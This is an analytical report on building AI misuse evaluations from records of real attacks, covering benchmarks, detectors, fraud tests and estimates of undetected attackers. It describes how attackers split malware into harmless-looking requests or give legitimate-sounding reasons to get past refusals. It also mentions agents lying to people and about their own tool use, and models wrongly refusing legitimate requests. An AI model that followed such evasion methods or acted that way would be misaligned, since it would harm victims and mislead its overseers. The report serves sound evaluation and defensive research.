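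Gemini 3 Pro solved none of the 13 from start to finish. After security experts reviewed the results, Google DeepMind took this as confirmation that the model was still below the critical level. The company didn't state how many of the 13 a model would have to solve to be judged to have reached that level.

A score of 0 out of 13 rules out the danger that the model can run sophisticated attacks by itself, at least with those tools and that many attempts. It is much weaker evidence about how far the model lowers attackers' costs. A model that completed nine of ten steps in every challenge and failed at the last would score zero, but it would save most of the work for an attacker with an expert on hand to do the remaining step. Google DeepMind recognises that partial automation can lower attackers' costs, which is why it analysed attacks by stage. The average number of steps completed would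 have been more informative. The AI Security Institute publishes that figure for its network, where Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 steps.

An outside tester came closer to measuring cost. It found that Gemini 3 Pro was faster than people at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering and well-defined uses of tools, but did less well on hard ones. Google DeepMind also had experts estimate how much of each stage of past attacks AI could automate, and used these estimates to interpret the scores. This is most of the information needed to calculate the cost differential score, but the company published neither the estimates nor a total.

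#### Results in 2026

Google DeepMind's February model card, *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), reports that the model has stronger cyber skills than Gemini 3 Pro. The model was again above the alert threshold and below the critical level. The card doesn't give the number of challenges solved, so the earlier results of 11 of 12 and 0 of 13 are still the figures for comparison. Readers can't tell whether Gemini 3.1 Pro completed any of the simulated attacks.

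The card does consider the cost of computing. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a mode called Deep Think, which uses more computing time on each problem. When Google DeepMind accounted for that cost, the model did considerably worse with Deep Think than without it. This matters to an attacker choosing between the two modes, but it doesn't show how either compares with paying a person.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) keeps the same basic approach for a newer model. The cyber assessment still goes from threat models to the critical capability level, followed by independent testing. Separate evaluations cover the safeguards, including how well they resist jailbreaks. How much a model helps an attacker depends on both its capabilities and its safeguards, because a skill that the safeguards reliably block doesn't save the attacker any work.

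Later that month, Google promoted another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, with a score of 88.2% on a different benchmark, SEC-bench Pro. Google was offering the model first to vetted defenders, according to *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026). The score can't be compared with 11 of 12 or 0 of 13 because the tasks are different. SEC-bench Pro also tests work on software vulnerabilities, which Rodriguez and colleagues thought already got most of evaluators' attention.

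## Other ways to turn misuse records into tests

Other evaluators base their tests more closely on real cases than Google DeepMind did. Some rebuild attacks from published reports, others write scenarios with police officers and officials who deal with the crime being tested, and AI companies can test new models on their own users' conversations. All three methods take more work than making up harmful requests, which is how researchers built some of the most widely used safety tests.

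### Invented prompts

AdvBench and HarmBench are collections of harmful requests that researchers use to check whether a model refuses. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared AdvBench's 520 requests in pairs and found that over 45% had at least one near-identical match, with a similarity of 0.95 or more. Over 11% were almost exact copies.

At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench's requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. HarmBench had fewer near-copies, with 16% of its requests having a match at the same threshold, compared with 3.5% of the maths problems. Similarity software probably rates short commands as more alike than maths problems, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference. Still, counting near-copies separately makes a test look more thorough than it is, because a model that refuses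 one request to hack a government database will almost certainly refuse four more like it.

The wording is also unusually open about harmful intent, with common phrases such as "steal confidential information" and "without getting caught". Golchin and Wetter argue that even unskilled attackers rarely write like this, because it makes a refusal more likely. They didn't check this against misuse records, which only partly support it. The Russian group that asked Gemini for AES encryption gave no hint of its purpose. But some of the Cambodian scammers told ChatGPT that they were scammers, and the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked outright for help with a covert campaign. A realistic test therefore needs both kinds of request. The right proportions are hard to know, because classifiers probably catch open requests more easily, which would make them overrepresented in the records.

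### Rebuilding reported campaigns

Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026), in *FragBench*, rebuilt 24 reported cases to study attackers who spread an attack over several conversations, so that no single request looks harmful. They searched public sources for attacks that probably involved language models. Nineteen of the 24 cases come from reports by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The team graded how sure it was that the attacker had used AI:

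| Evidence of AI use | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directly observed, in an AI company's records or in malware that called a model | 13 | QUIETVAULT, malware that used AI tools already on the victim's computer |
| Inferred by a company, or found only in malware never seen in use | 5 | MalTerminal, a program that has GPT-4 write malicious code as it runs |
| Unconfirmed | 6 | A ransomware attack on the Canadian chain London Drugs |

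At least four of the six unconfirmed cases aren't campaigns. Two are statistics from Microsoft, one of which is that 54% of recipients clicked on AI-written phishing emails, compared with 12% for ordinary ones. A third is the market for criminal chatbots, and a fourth is a generic exercise in exploring a company's user accounts. A statistic has no sequence of steps, so the team must have made up most of the attack. An evaluator who wants confirmed cases of AI misuse should use only the other 13, which include the GTG-1002 espionage campaign.

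#### From a report to a working attack

For each case, the team wrote a prompt that asked a model to carry out the attack, or as much of it as they could easily describe to a single AI agent. Claude Opus then divided the prompt into 4 to 16 smaller requests. The team replaced details such as file names and internet addresses with variables, which let them generate 100 versions of each case, or 25,400 requests in total. A second team member checked each rebuilt case against the original report. The team also tried having a model build the cases directly from the reports, but found this too unreliable.

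Next, a model carried out the requests in a closed environment with 24 sets of simulated tools for tasks such as scanning a network or sending email. Another model judged whether the attacker had achieved the goal. If not, the team corrected the requests by hand and tried again.

As a result, every attack in the finished collection works, although some of the originals may never have been used. FragBench therefore can't show how often such attacks succeed. The 100 versions of each case all come from a single report, so they don't add evidence about attackers. The collection covers 22 ATT&CK techniques, compared with 482 techniques and sub-techniques in Anthropic's study of banned accounts.

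#### How well detectors found the attacks

FragBench mainly tests detection. Mehta and colleagues trained seven programs to recognise attacks by linking a user's actions across conversations. The programs' F1 scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of malicious actions found.

These scores are probably too optimistic. The attack records come from requests that a model carried out in the simulated environment, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the harmless records, including the tools' replies. A detector could do well partly by picking up on this difference in how the records were made. In an early version, the harmless sessions were so short that separating them from the attacks was almost trivial. The team fixed this but acknowledges that other differences may remain. The detectors had also trained on other versions of the same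 campaigns, so their scores don't measure how well they would recognise a new one.

### Writing scenarios with people who know the crime

Police officers know how frauds work, even if they may not know what fraudsters ask AI models. Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute used this knowledge in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) to test how much language models help with romance scams, identity theft and CEO scams (in which a criminal poses as an executive to get an employee to transfer money).

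The team drew on incident databases, research and the UK's fraud law to divide these crimes into six stages: planning, gathering information about targets, faking identities and documents, deceiving the victim, avoiding detection, and reaching more victims. In workshops, law enforcement and policy experts reviewed the stages, the choice of frauds, the descriptions of the criminals, the prompts and the scoring rules. They also scored sample answers. The experts could correct unrealistic details and suggest changes, but the team wrote the drafts, so the test may miss methods that nobody in the workshops thought of.

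Each fraud had three versions, with a criminal who lacked technical skills, a criminal who had them, or an organised group. A test consisted of 12 messages, two for each stage, with the second asking for more detail. The team wrote one set of messages that stated the criminal purpose and another that gave a legitimate-sounding reason. This produced 216 prompts:

3 frauds × 3 kinds of criminal × 12 messages × 2 wordings = 216

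The team gave these to 14 models, including two that other developers had altered so they no longer refuse. It tested some models at several reasoning settings, and all of them with and without simple jailbreaks. The team ran each of the 20,088 resulting combinations five times.

#### How much the models helped

GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 6 on two scales. Actionability measures whether a criminal could use the answer straight away, and information access measures whether it goes beyond what a web search would easily find.

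| Score | Actionability | Share of answers | Information access | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Refusal or generic information | 88.5% | Refusal or what a basic search would find | 67.5% |
| 3 | Draft that needs more work | 5.9% | Better organised than manual research | 25.0% |
| 4–6 | Ready-to-use material or tools | 5.6% | Detailed guidance or hard-to-find information | 7.5% |

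Mai and colleagues conclude that the models gave little help unless someone made a serious effort to get round their safeguards. That is a fair summary for ready-made materials. The results for information are less reassuring, because almost a third of the answers (32.5%) scored above the level of a basic web search. But the scale relies on the experts' sense of what is easy to find, not on a measurement of what a criminal could find with a search engine.

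The percentages also depend on the mix of prompts and models. Half the prompts openly stated a criminal purpose, which real users may do much more or less often. When prompts gave a legitimate-sounding reason instead, average scores rose by 0.86 points for actionability and 1.20 for information access. The difference was largest for identity theft, presumably because the models recognised openly criminal requests about hacking but answered similar questions about security research. The simple jailbreaks had no clear effect, and the criminal's level of skill made very little difference.

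#### Willingness and ability in one score

The choice of model mattered most for actionability. With legitimate-sounding prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.45, while an altered version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, averaged 3.26. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is much more capable, so its low score must mainly reflect its safeguards. The scores don't measure how much help a strong model could give without safeguards. Even the two altered models scored 4 or higher for actionability in only 22.5% of answers, but both were fairly small, and a stronger model with its safeguards removed might have done much better.

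The grading adds some uncertainty. On actionability, GPT-4.1 agreed with the human experts less than the experts agreed with each other (0.72 compared with 0.85). One answer that scored 4 gave backstories for fake dating profiles while advising the user to be "authentic and honest". Models could also respond differently to the same prompt. One refused a request because the earlier messages suggested criminal intent, but gave technical details when the team ran it again.

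A more basic problem is that the test measures information and written materials, while the scammers in OpenAI's reports mostly used ChatGPT to save labour. Twelve fixed messages can't measure how many more victims a scammer can handle that way. The evaluation also left out images, audio and video, which much of the reported fraud uses. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now several generations old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. It would be easy to reuse the method on newer models and add a measured comparison with web search.

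### Testing new models on real conversations

AI companies can test a new model on real conversations instead of imagining what users might type. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, show how this kind of test has developed.

The *GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, February 2025) used the public WildChat conversations, taking the 200 in each category of harmful content whose last user message scored highest on OpenAI's automatic filter. The messages were real, but this method favours the most blatant ones, which is also the problem with AdvBench.

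By August 2025, recent models were getting nearly perfect scores on OpenAI's standard set of harmful requests. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) therefore added a harder set, called Production Benchmarks, of long conversations representative of those on OpenAI's services. On threatening hate speech, gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models, did significantly worse than the older GPT-4o and about the same as o4-mini, another OpenAI model, which scored 72.4%. On a separate test that added known jailbreaks to standard requests, gpt-5-main gave safe answers to 97.8% of prompts about abuse, disinformation and hate. The two tests cover somewhat different content, but the gap suggests that a model can resist known jailbreaks and still fail in long, realistic conversations.

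OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the Production Benchmarks as difficult cases that earlier models had not handled well. OpenAI ran them without the other safeguards that protect its live services, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Astra matched or beat its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in every category. It also did better on a newer set in which the model can act through connected services. For that set, OpenAI checks the model's actions as well as its final answer.

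#### Why past failures make new models look better

Choosing cases that earlier models got wrong gives a new model an advantage. Suppose two models each mishandle 1% of requests, but only half of those requests are the same. On a test built from the first model's failures, the first model will score 0% and the second 50%, so the second will look much safer even though the two are equally safe. Some of Astra's improvement may come from this effect, though OpenAI also reports better results on other kinds of test.

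In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used another model to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they compared the misbehaviour this predicted with what happened. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four GPT-5 models.

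In 92% of cases where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. OpenAI's hand-picked difficult prompts did so in only 54%, which is close to chance. The comparison probably covers fewer than 30 cases, since the difficult prompts exist for only about nine kinds of content and the study tested predictions for three releases. But it is good evidence that a higher score on difficult prompts doesn't necessarily mean less harmful output in practice.

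The random sample was worse at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better on average than assuming the rates would not change from the previous model, though it did better for most behaviours that changed substantially. Its largest error was a factor of 21.

#### What random samples miss

Random sampling works for common misuse but not for rare attacks. An evaluator who samples 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of misuse that occurs in 3 out of every 100,000. For an attack that appears in one conversation in 10 million, the evaluator would need to sample about 30 million to have the same chance. Evaluators who want to test responses to espionage will therefore still need cases selected by investigators.

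Williams and colleagues also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, software that connects to the models directly, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Attackers may well prefer some of these, since most banned accounts in Anthropic's study misused a coding agent.

Outsiders can try the same method with public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, 2026) had newer OpenAI models continue about 100,000 WildChat conversations and compared the rates of problems with those in real traffic. The predicted rates were off by a factor of roughly three on average, which is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old. But errors were about 37 times larger for the problems most closely tied to agents, such as a model lying about its use of tools. WildChat is therefore a much better basis for testing chatbots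 than agents.

### Tests of refusal and tests of capability

OpenAI's production tests measure whether a model avoids giving harmful help. Capability tests measure whether a model is able to do a harmful task, so evaluators often run them on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. A model can score high on both. OpenAI says Astra responds more safely to harmful requests than Sol but is also the company's first model to reach Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework.

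Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models. Separate tests found that it had the strongest cyber skills of any model Anthropic had released. The card's summary describes the refusal tests by type of request and doesn't connect them to banned accounts, so OpenAI's cards are clearer examples of tests built from real use.

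Evaluators can also use one test to measure both what a model can do and whether it refuses. Anthropic asked two versions of Claude Opus 5 to run an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version was far from able to run one by itself, and the released version refused. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored high enough to suggest a serious capability for manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and the people being influenced were simulated.

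*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, a 2026 study of AI agents that operate phones, separately tests whether an agent refuses a harmful task, whether it can choose the right steps, and whether it completes the task on a real phone. Software blocks the final harmful action. These tests are expensive, but they can show when an agent that agrees to help is less dangerous than its answer suggests because it can't navigate a menu.

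Misuse records are easier to turn into refusal tests than capability tests, because an evaluator can send a recorded request to a new model. A capability test also needs a target, tools and a way to recognise success, which a log of prompts rarely contains. But refusal tests need harmless requests as well, since a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also wrongly refused more legitimate ones, which a test built only from misuse records would not have detected.

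### Is a rebuilt case still real-world data?

Many tests that researchers describe as based on real cases contain very little of the original material. For *GAVEL* (2026), a study of how to detect misuse from a model's internal activity, GPT-4.1 wrote every message in 150 conversations for each of nine types of misuse, including some "inspired by real-world cases" such as tax and romance scams.

| Test | Taken from real cases | Added by researchers or a model |
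|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | The conversation up to the user's last message | The new model's reply |
| Mehta and colleagues | The attacker's goal and methods, where a report describes them | The requests, simulated tools and harmless sessions |
| Mai and colleagues | The types of fraud and their stages | All the messages and the criminals' profiles |
| *GAVEL* | The general type of scam | The whole conversation |

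A rebuilt case can still be a good test of whether a model would help with an attack like one that somebody carried out. But it isn't evidence of what attackers type, how often they try, or what they do after a refusal, because the researchers or their model supplied those details. Models tend to write typical examples, so they may well leave out the mistakes, changes of plan and irrelevant questions that are common in real logs. A detector trained on these conversations could perform poorly on real ones.

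Williams and colleagues found that their largest prediction errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the live service, including its tools. If the two had matched perfectly, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Using conversations with an older model added fairly little error. They studied ordinary ChatGPT use, but the same problem could affect FragBench, where all the tools are simulated.

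Anyone with the original logs could measure how differently a model responds to a reconstructed attack. Anthropic has records of GTG-1002, and Gambit Security has the prompts from the Mexican breach. Researchers who had seen only the public reports could rebuild these attacks. The companies could then give the real and rebuilt prompts to the same model and compare how often it refuses. If the rates were similar, evaluators could rely on rebuilt cases with much more confidence, at least for testing refusal.

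## Which claims about risk the evidence can support

A misuse corpus is usually enough to show that a kind of misuse happens. Companies and evaluators often want to claim more, such as which misuse is most common or how the next model will help attackers. The table lists six claims, from easiest to hardest to support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a misuse corpus provides |
|---|---|---|
| This misuse happens | One case with good evidence of intent | Usually enough |
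| This is the mix of misuse | How likely each kind is to be detected, compared with the others | Counts, but rarely detection rates |
| Misuse is growing | Unchanged detection, or a correction for the changes | Counts over time, mostly uncorrected |
| This is how common misuse is | An estimate of the cases nobody detected | Detected cases only |
| AI made attacks worse | Outcomes, and a comparison with attacks without AI | Few outcomes and no comparison |
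| The next model will enable this | Tests of that model, and evidence that attackers would use it this way | Requests to older models |

### What a single case can establish

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes Russian-speaking criminals who used several ChatGPT accounts to develop malware that steals passwords. ChatGPT refused their openly malicious requests, so they asked for components that are harmless by themselves and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI tied the accounts to criminal groups because the users posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. This is good evidence that criminals try to build malware with ChatGPT, even though OpenAI couldn't verify what they did with the code.

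Finding no cases of a kind of misuse is much weaker evidence than finding some, because it may mean either that nobody attempts it or that a company is bad at detecting it. If the company detects 10% of such attempts and ten people each try once, it has about a 35% chance of missing all ten (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

### How detection changes the mix and the trend

A company usually detects some kinds of misuse better than others, which distorts the mix in its records. Suppose that attackers make 900 phishing attempts and 100 intrusion attempts in each of two years. The company detects 10% of the phishing in both years, but the share of intrusions it detects rises from 25% to 50%. Its records would show 90 phishing attempts each year, while recorded intrusions would double from 25 to 50 even though the number of attempts stayed the same.

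| | Real attempts each year | Recorded a year earlier | Recorded now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 900 | 90 | 90 |
| Intrusion | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| Intrusions as a share of the total | 10% | 22% | 36% |

Intrusions make up only 10% of real attempts, but their share of the corpus has risen from 22% to 36%. The number recorded has doubled. Both increases occurred without any change in real attempts.

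If the company knew the detection rates, it could correct the distortion by dividing each count by its rate (90 / 0.1 = 900 and 50 / 0.5 = 100). To correct only the mix, it would need just the ratio between the rates. If it knew only that it was between 2 and 10 times as likely to detect an intrusion as a phishing attempt, it could calculate that intrusions make up between 5% and 22% of real attempts. That range is wide, but it excludes the 36% share found among detected attempts.

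Companies could estimate these rates by having their own staff make, say, 100 disguised attempts of each kind and counting how many the investigators catch. The estimate would be too high if real attackers hide better than the staff. It would still be more informative than a count alone, and publishing it as a range would reveal very little to attackers.

The same problem affects comparisons between harmful and helpful use. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as to run them. Scammers have a reason to hide their purpose that people checking a suspicious message don't have. If OpenAI recognised 90% of the scam checking but only 30% of the scamming, a recorded ratio of 3 to 1 would mean that the two were equally common.

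For trends, the detection rate doesn't matter as long as it stays the same, but companies constantly improve their classifiers. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56% in the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher. Companies can correct for this by running the current classifier on a saved random sample of last year's conversations. In the example, this would detect the same share of intrusions in both years. Companies that delete old conversations to protect users' privacy can't do this, but they could run the old and new classifiers side by side for a few months before switching.

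Even a real increase in misuse has to be compared with the number of users. If a service's users and the misuse on it both double, the average user is no more likely to be an attacker than before, although victims may face twice as many attacks. A company deciding how to treat its customers needs the rate of misuse per user, while the police need the total amount.

### Estimating the attackers nobody has seen

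Measuring how common misuse is means estimating how much of it no company has detected. Ecologists solve a similar problem when they count fish by comparing two catches. The same method works for lists of people.

Suppose one AI company has identified 400 attackers and another has identified 300, with 60 on both lists. The first company found 60 of the second company's 300, or 20%. If it is equally good at finding everyone else, its 400 attackers are 20% of the total, so there are 2,000 in all:

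N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000

Here n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of attackers on both. Together the companies have found 640 different attackers (400 + 300 − 60), so another 1,360 remain undetected.

The UK government used a more elaborate version of this method to estimate that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery in 2013. The estimate was part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) reproduces the data, which came from police forces, local authorities, charities and others. Their lists named 2,744 people in total, and only 221 of them appeared on more than one list. The estimate of how many thousands were missing from every list therefore depended on how those 221 people were distributed across the lists.

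#### Conditions that attackers don't meet

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), which applies such methods to deaths in Gaza, sets out four conditions for the basic formula. The population must stay the same while the lists are compiled. Everyone must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and being on one list must not affect the chance of being on the other. The matching of people across lists must also be free of errors.

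Attackers probably violate all four assumptions. They start and stop, and they use different aliases on different services. If the two companies failed to recognise 20 of the 60 attackers they had in common, the estimate would rise from 2,000 to 3,000.

Attackers also differ in how careful they are. Suppose 500 attackers are careless and 1,500 are careful, and each company independently catches half of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones. Each list then has 325 names, with about 129 on both, nearly all of them careless. The formula gives about 820 attackers, less than half of the actual 2,000. An analyst who saw only the lists could not tell this situation from one with 820 equally careful attackers.

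This is a general limitation of the method. Binette and Steorts explain that the data contain no information about how the chance of being missed by every list relates to the patterns in the lists. Researchers with three or more lists can allow for some links between the lists, but they must still make an assumption about the people nobody recorded. They can run a partial check by treating everyone on one list as a complete population and testing whether the other lists correctly predict its size.

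#### Why shared leads break the estimate

AI companies violate the independence condition whenever they tell each other about attackers. Suppose the first company in the original example tells the second about 100 of its 400 attackers. All 100 also use the second company's service, and it bans them. It would have found 15 of them anyway, so its list grows by 85, from 300 to 385, and so does the overlap, from 60 to 145:

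400 × 385 / 145 ≈ 1,062

The estimate falls by almost half, although the number of attackers hasn't changed and the companies still know of the same 640. Someone who believed the lower estimate would conclude that the companies had found 60% of all attackers, when they had found 32%.

The companies could correct this if they kept a record of every tip. They would remove the 100 shared attackers from both lists, estimate the rest, and add the 100 back:

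300 × 285 / 45 + 100 = 2,000

This works only if the shared attackers are typical. But companies probably share the most serious cases, which the other company would have been more likely to find on its own.

Published reports also act as tips. In 2025 Anthropic exposed an influence operation, and OpenAI thanked it for the detailed report, which let OpenAI link the operation to people it had banned the year before. OpenAI's report on this link also covered other accounts, which matched hacking groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already described. Such tips help stop attackers, but they also mean the companies' lists were never independent.

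Lists can depend on each other even if the companies never communicate. *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) distinguishes dependence caused by contact between the lists from dependence caused by the events themselves. A ban can cause the second kind. An attacker who loses a Claude account may move to ChatGPT, where OpenAI may catch them, or may become more careful and harder to catch anywhere.

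Shared leads and differences in carefulness both make the estimate too low, so it might serve as a rough minimum if the companies could match attackers reliably. But attackers who stick to one service make it too high, since they can never appear on both lists.

### Whether AI made attacks worse

Anthropic defines uplift in terms of harm, but most records end before any harm occurs. OpenAI could see the code that ChatGPT wrote for the Russian-speaking criminals, but not whether they stole anyone's passwords.

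For its three cyber cases, OpenAI reported no evidence that its models had given attackers new capabilities. This is useful evidence about capability uplift, but it doesn't rule out throughput uplift. One group of Chinese-speaking operators used ChatGPT mainly to work faster and to write phishing emails in several languages.

#### Refusals and other models

Refusals make uplift harder to measure because they cut attempts short. An attacker whom ChatGPT refuses may give up, reword the request to look harmless, or switch to another model, and OpenAI can follow only those who stay on ChatGPT. The help in its records therefore comes mostly from requests that looked harmless. OpenAI says that a meaningful share of the activity it investigates falls in this "gray zone", which includes translating text and modifying code. An analyst who saw only such requests might conclude that AI is of little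 use to attackers, even though the safeguards may have blocked the requests where it would have helped more. A corpus should record, for each request, whether the model refused, tried and failed, or helped.

Attackers who use several models leave an incomplete record with each company. The Chinese-speaking operators asked ChatGPT about automating more of their phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model, but OpenAI couldn't confirm whether they went ahead. A Russian influence operation used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for another company's video generator. If an attacker writes emails with one model, malware with a second and runs the intrusion with a third, each company may see a fairly minor offender. Adding the companies' totals would then count that attacker three times and still not show the full attack.

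Nobody has central records of how people use open-weight models. If skilled attackers prefer to run their own models, as Google's analysts suggested some Russian groups might, the most capable attackers are the most likely to be missing from companies' records. The attackers in those records will then be less skilled, on average, than attackers overall.

Evidence about harm has to come from elsewhere, such as controlled studies or statistics on victims. Investigators can also compare a group's attacks before and after it adopted AI, though other things may also have changed.

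### What the next model will enable

Misuse records cover only models that attackers have already used. If the bans in Guru and colleagues' study were spread evenly over the year, the average case was about nine months old when the study came out. Anthropic's September report was more recent, but its misuse cases involved almost no use of the company's strongest models.

Guru and colleagues present their study as a guide to how attackers will probably misuse more capable models. It can help predict attackers' goals, since people who steal passwords today will probably still want passwords next year, but it is a worse guide to their methods. Only 6.5% of the accounts used Claude to move through a victim's network, because Claude was bad at it, its safeguards prevented it, or most of the attackers never reached that stage. A more capable model would change the figure a lot if lack of ability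 was the obstacle, and much less otherwise.

Failed attempts would help separate these explanations. If attackers asked for help moving through networks and Claude tried but failed, an evaluator could give the same tasks to the new model before its release. If the new model succeeded, that would be good evidence that it removes an obstacle real attackers have met. These tasks still wouldn't reveal uses that nobody has thought to ask for, so evaluators also need to test abilities that don't appear in any record of misuse attempts.

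### The 2025 critique of cyber evaluations

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), two researchers at the technology company Cisco, argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that evaluators can learn little about risk from most cyber tests. They start from the standard view that a risk assessment has three parts: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating its consequences. Evaluators identify a hazard when they choose a capability to test. Their results provide part of the frequency estimate, because attackers are more likely to use a model that works reliably, but no information about consequences.

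Lukošiūtė and Swanda propose filling the gap by assessing whether attackers would adopt a capability and how much harm would follow. Attackers are more likely to adopt it if it cuts costs, lets them reach more victims, requires little expertise, or helps them avoid detection. The harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible, and how many more people it enables to carry out attacks.

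#### Phishing as a test of the argument

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, even though ChatGPT had been released in November 2022 and language models write fluent emails cheaply. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry group, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that offered free web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing the emails was probably never the main constraint on phishing.

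The researcher Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. A test of how convincing a model's emails are would measure the wrong skill for such scammers.

The closure of one free service is good evidence that web addresses were a bottleneck for some phishing operations. The statistics are weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because they count reported attacks, not how many succeed or how much victims lose. A criminal who sends the same number of emails but fools twice as many people would barely change the count. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allow that attackers may have been adopting AI slowly.

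#### High compliance but only moderate risk

They then tested their approach on ordinary chatbot help, which existing tests mostly ignored. They wrote 100 technical questions from entries in MITRE ATT&CK, in the neutral wording an attacker might use. One was how to search part of a running Linux system for API keys. They also wrote a version of each question that revealed the malicious purpose, and compared both sets with 40 hacking requests from HarmBench.

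| Model | Answered HarmBench requests | Answered when the purpose was stated | Answered neutral questions | Correct on neutral questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

An evaluator who used only HarmBench would have concluded that these models refuse most hacking requests, but the models answered nearly all of the neutral questions. A system administrator might also ask many of those questions, so Lukošiūtė and Swanda don't think it would be sensible to refuse them.

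The models answered about nine questions in ten and got roughly half right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as only moderate. They thought this kind of help made attackers somewhat faster but didn't let them attack many more victims, cut costs much, or enable complete beginners to carry out an attack.

Their main point is right, because a test score can't be converted into risk without evidence about attackers and victims. But their own rating has the same weakness, because they measured only compliance and accuracy and relied on judgement for everything else, including how much time the answers would save. Another expert could accept every number in the table and still rate the risk as either high or low.

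Lukošiūtė and Swanda's questions were also partly imagined. None covered resource development, the ATT&CK tactic that includes writing malware, although two thirds of the accounts in Anthropic's later study used Claude for malware development. None covered moving through a network either. They understandably chose techniques they could describe in detail and mark automatically, but choosing this way can lead evaluators to test what is easy to test.

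The moderate rating applied to chatbots in early 2025. Lukošiūtė and Swanda warned that automating the later stages of an attack could soon change the rating, and in September 2025 GTG-1002 used Claude to run much of an intrusion. This supports their advice to repeat risk assessments regularly, because a reassuring conclusion can quickly go out of date.

#### Whether grounded tests are still worth having

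Lukošiūtė and Swanda consider the objection that evaluators should track many capabilities as an early warning, because nobody can predict which will become dangerous. They reply that researchers have limited time, so they need some way to choose which capabilities to track. They point to machine learning security, where researchers spent a decade studying images altered to fool AI systems, although hardly anyone documented criminals using such images to cause harm.

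Misuse records offer one way to choose test tasks, since a recorded attempt at least reflects something an attacker wanted to do, and an invented task may not. The difference between the HarmBench and neutral results also shows how much the wording of a task matters. OpenAI later found that ordinary ChatGPT conversations predicted changes in misbehaviour far better than hand-picked difficult prompts did. That also suggests basing tests on real use, although the finding concerned misbehaviour in general and not attacks.

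Tests based on real attacks are better than imagined ones for finding out whether a model would help with known kinds of misuse. They don't answer the critique, though, because even a realistic test measures only what the model does. If a company reports that its model failed 20% of tests based on real attacks, that figure doesn't show how many attacks will follow or how much harm they will do.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend making test results more informative about risk by comparing the model with the tools attackers already have and by estimating costs. They cite a 2024 analysis in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that AI cost about one thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks that both people and AI could do. A saving that large could make some attacks profitable for the first time, even if the model did nothing new.

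### Who can check the work

Outsiders can't verify most of the findings discussed so far, because Google's records and challenges are private, as are the details of Anthropic's scoring. The companies have good reasons for this secrecy, but it means the company whose model is being tested often chooses the records, writes or buys the tests, and interprets the results.

#### What companies share with each other

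Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum under a voluntary agreement from March 2025. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The companies may use what they receive to design safety evaluations, among other things.

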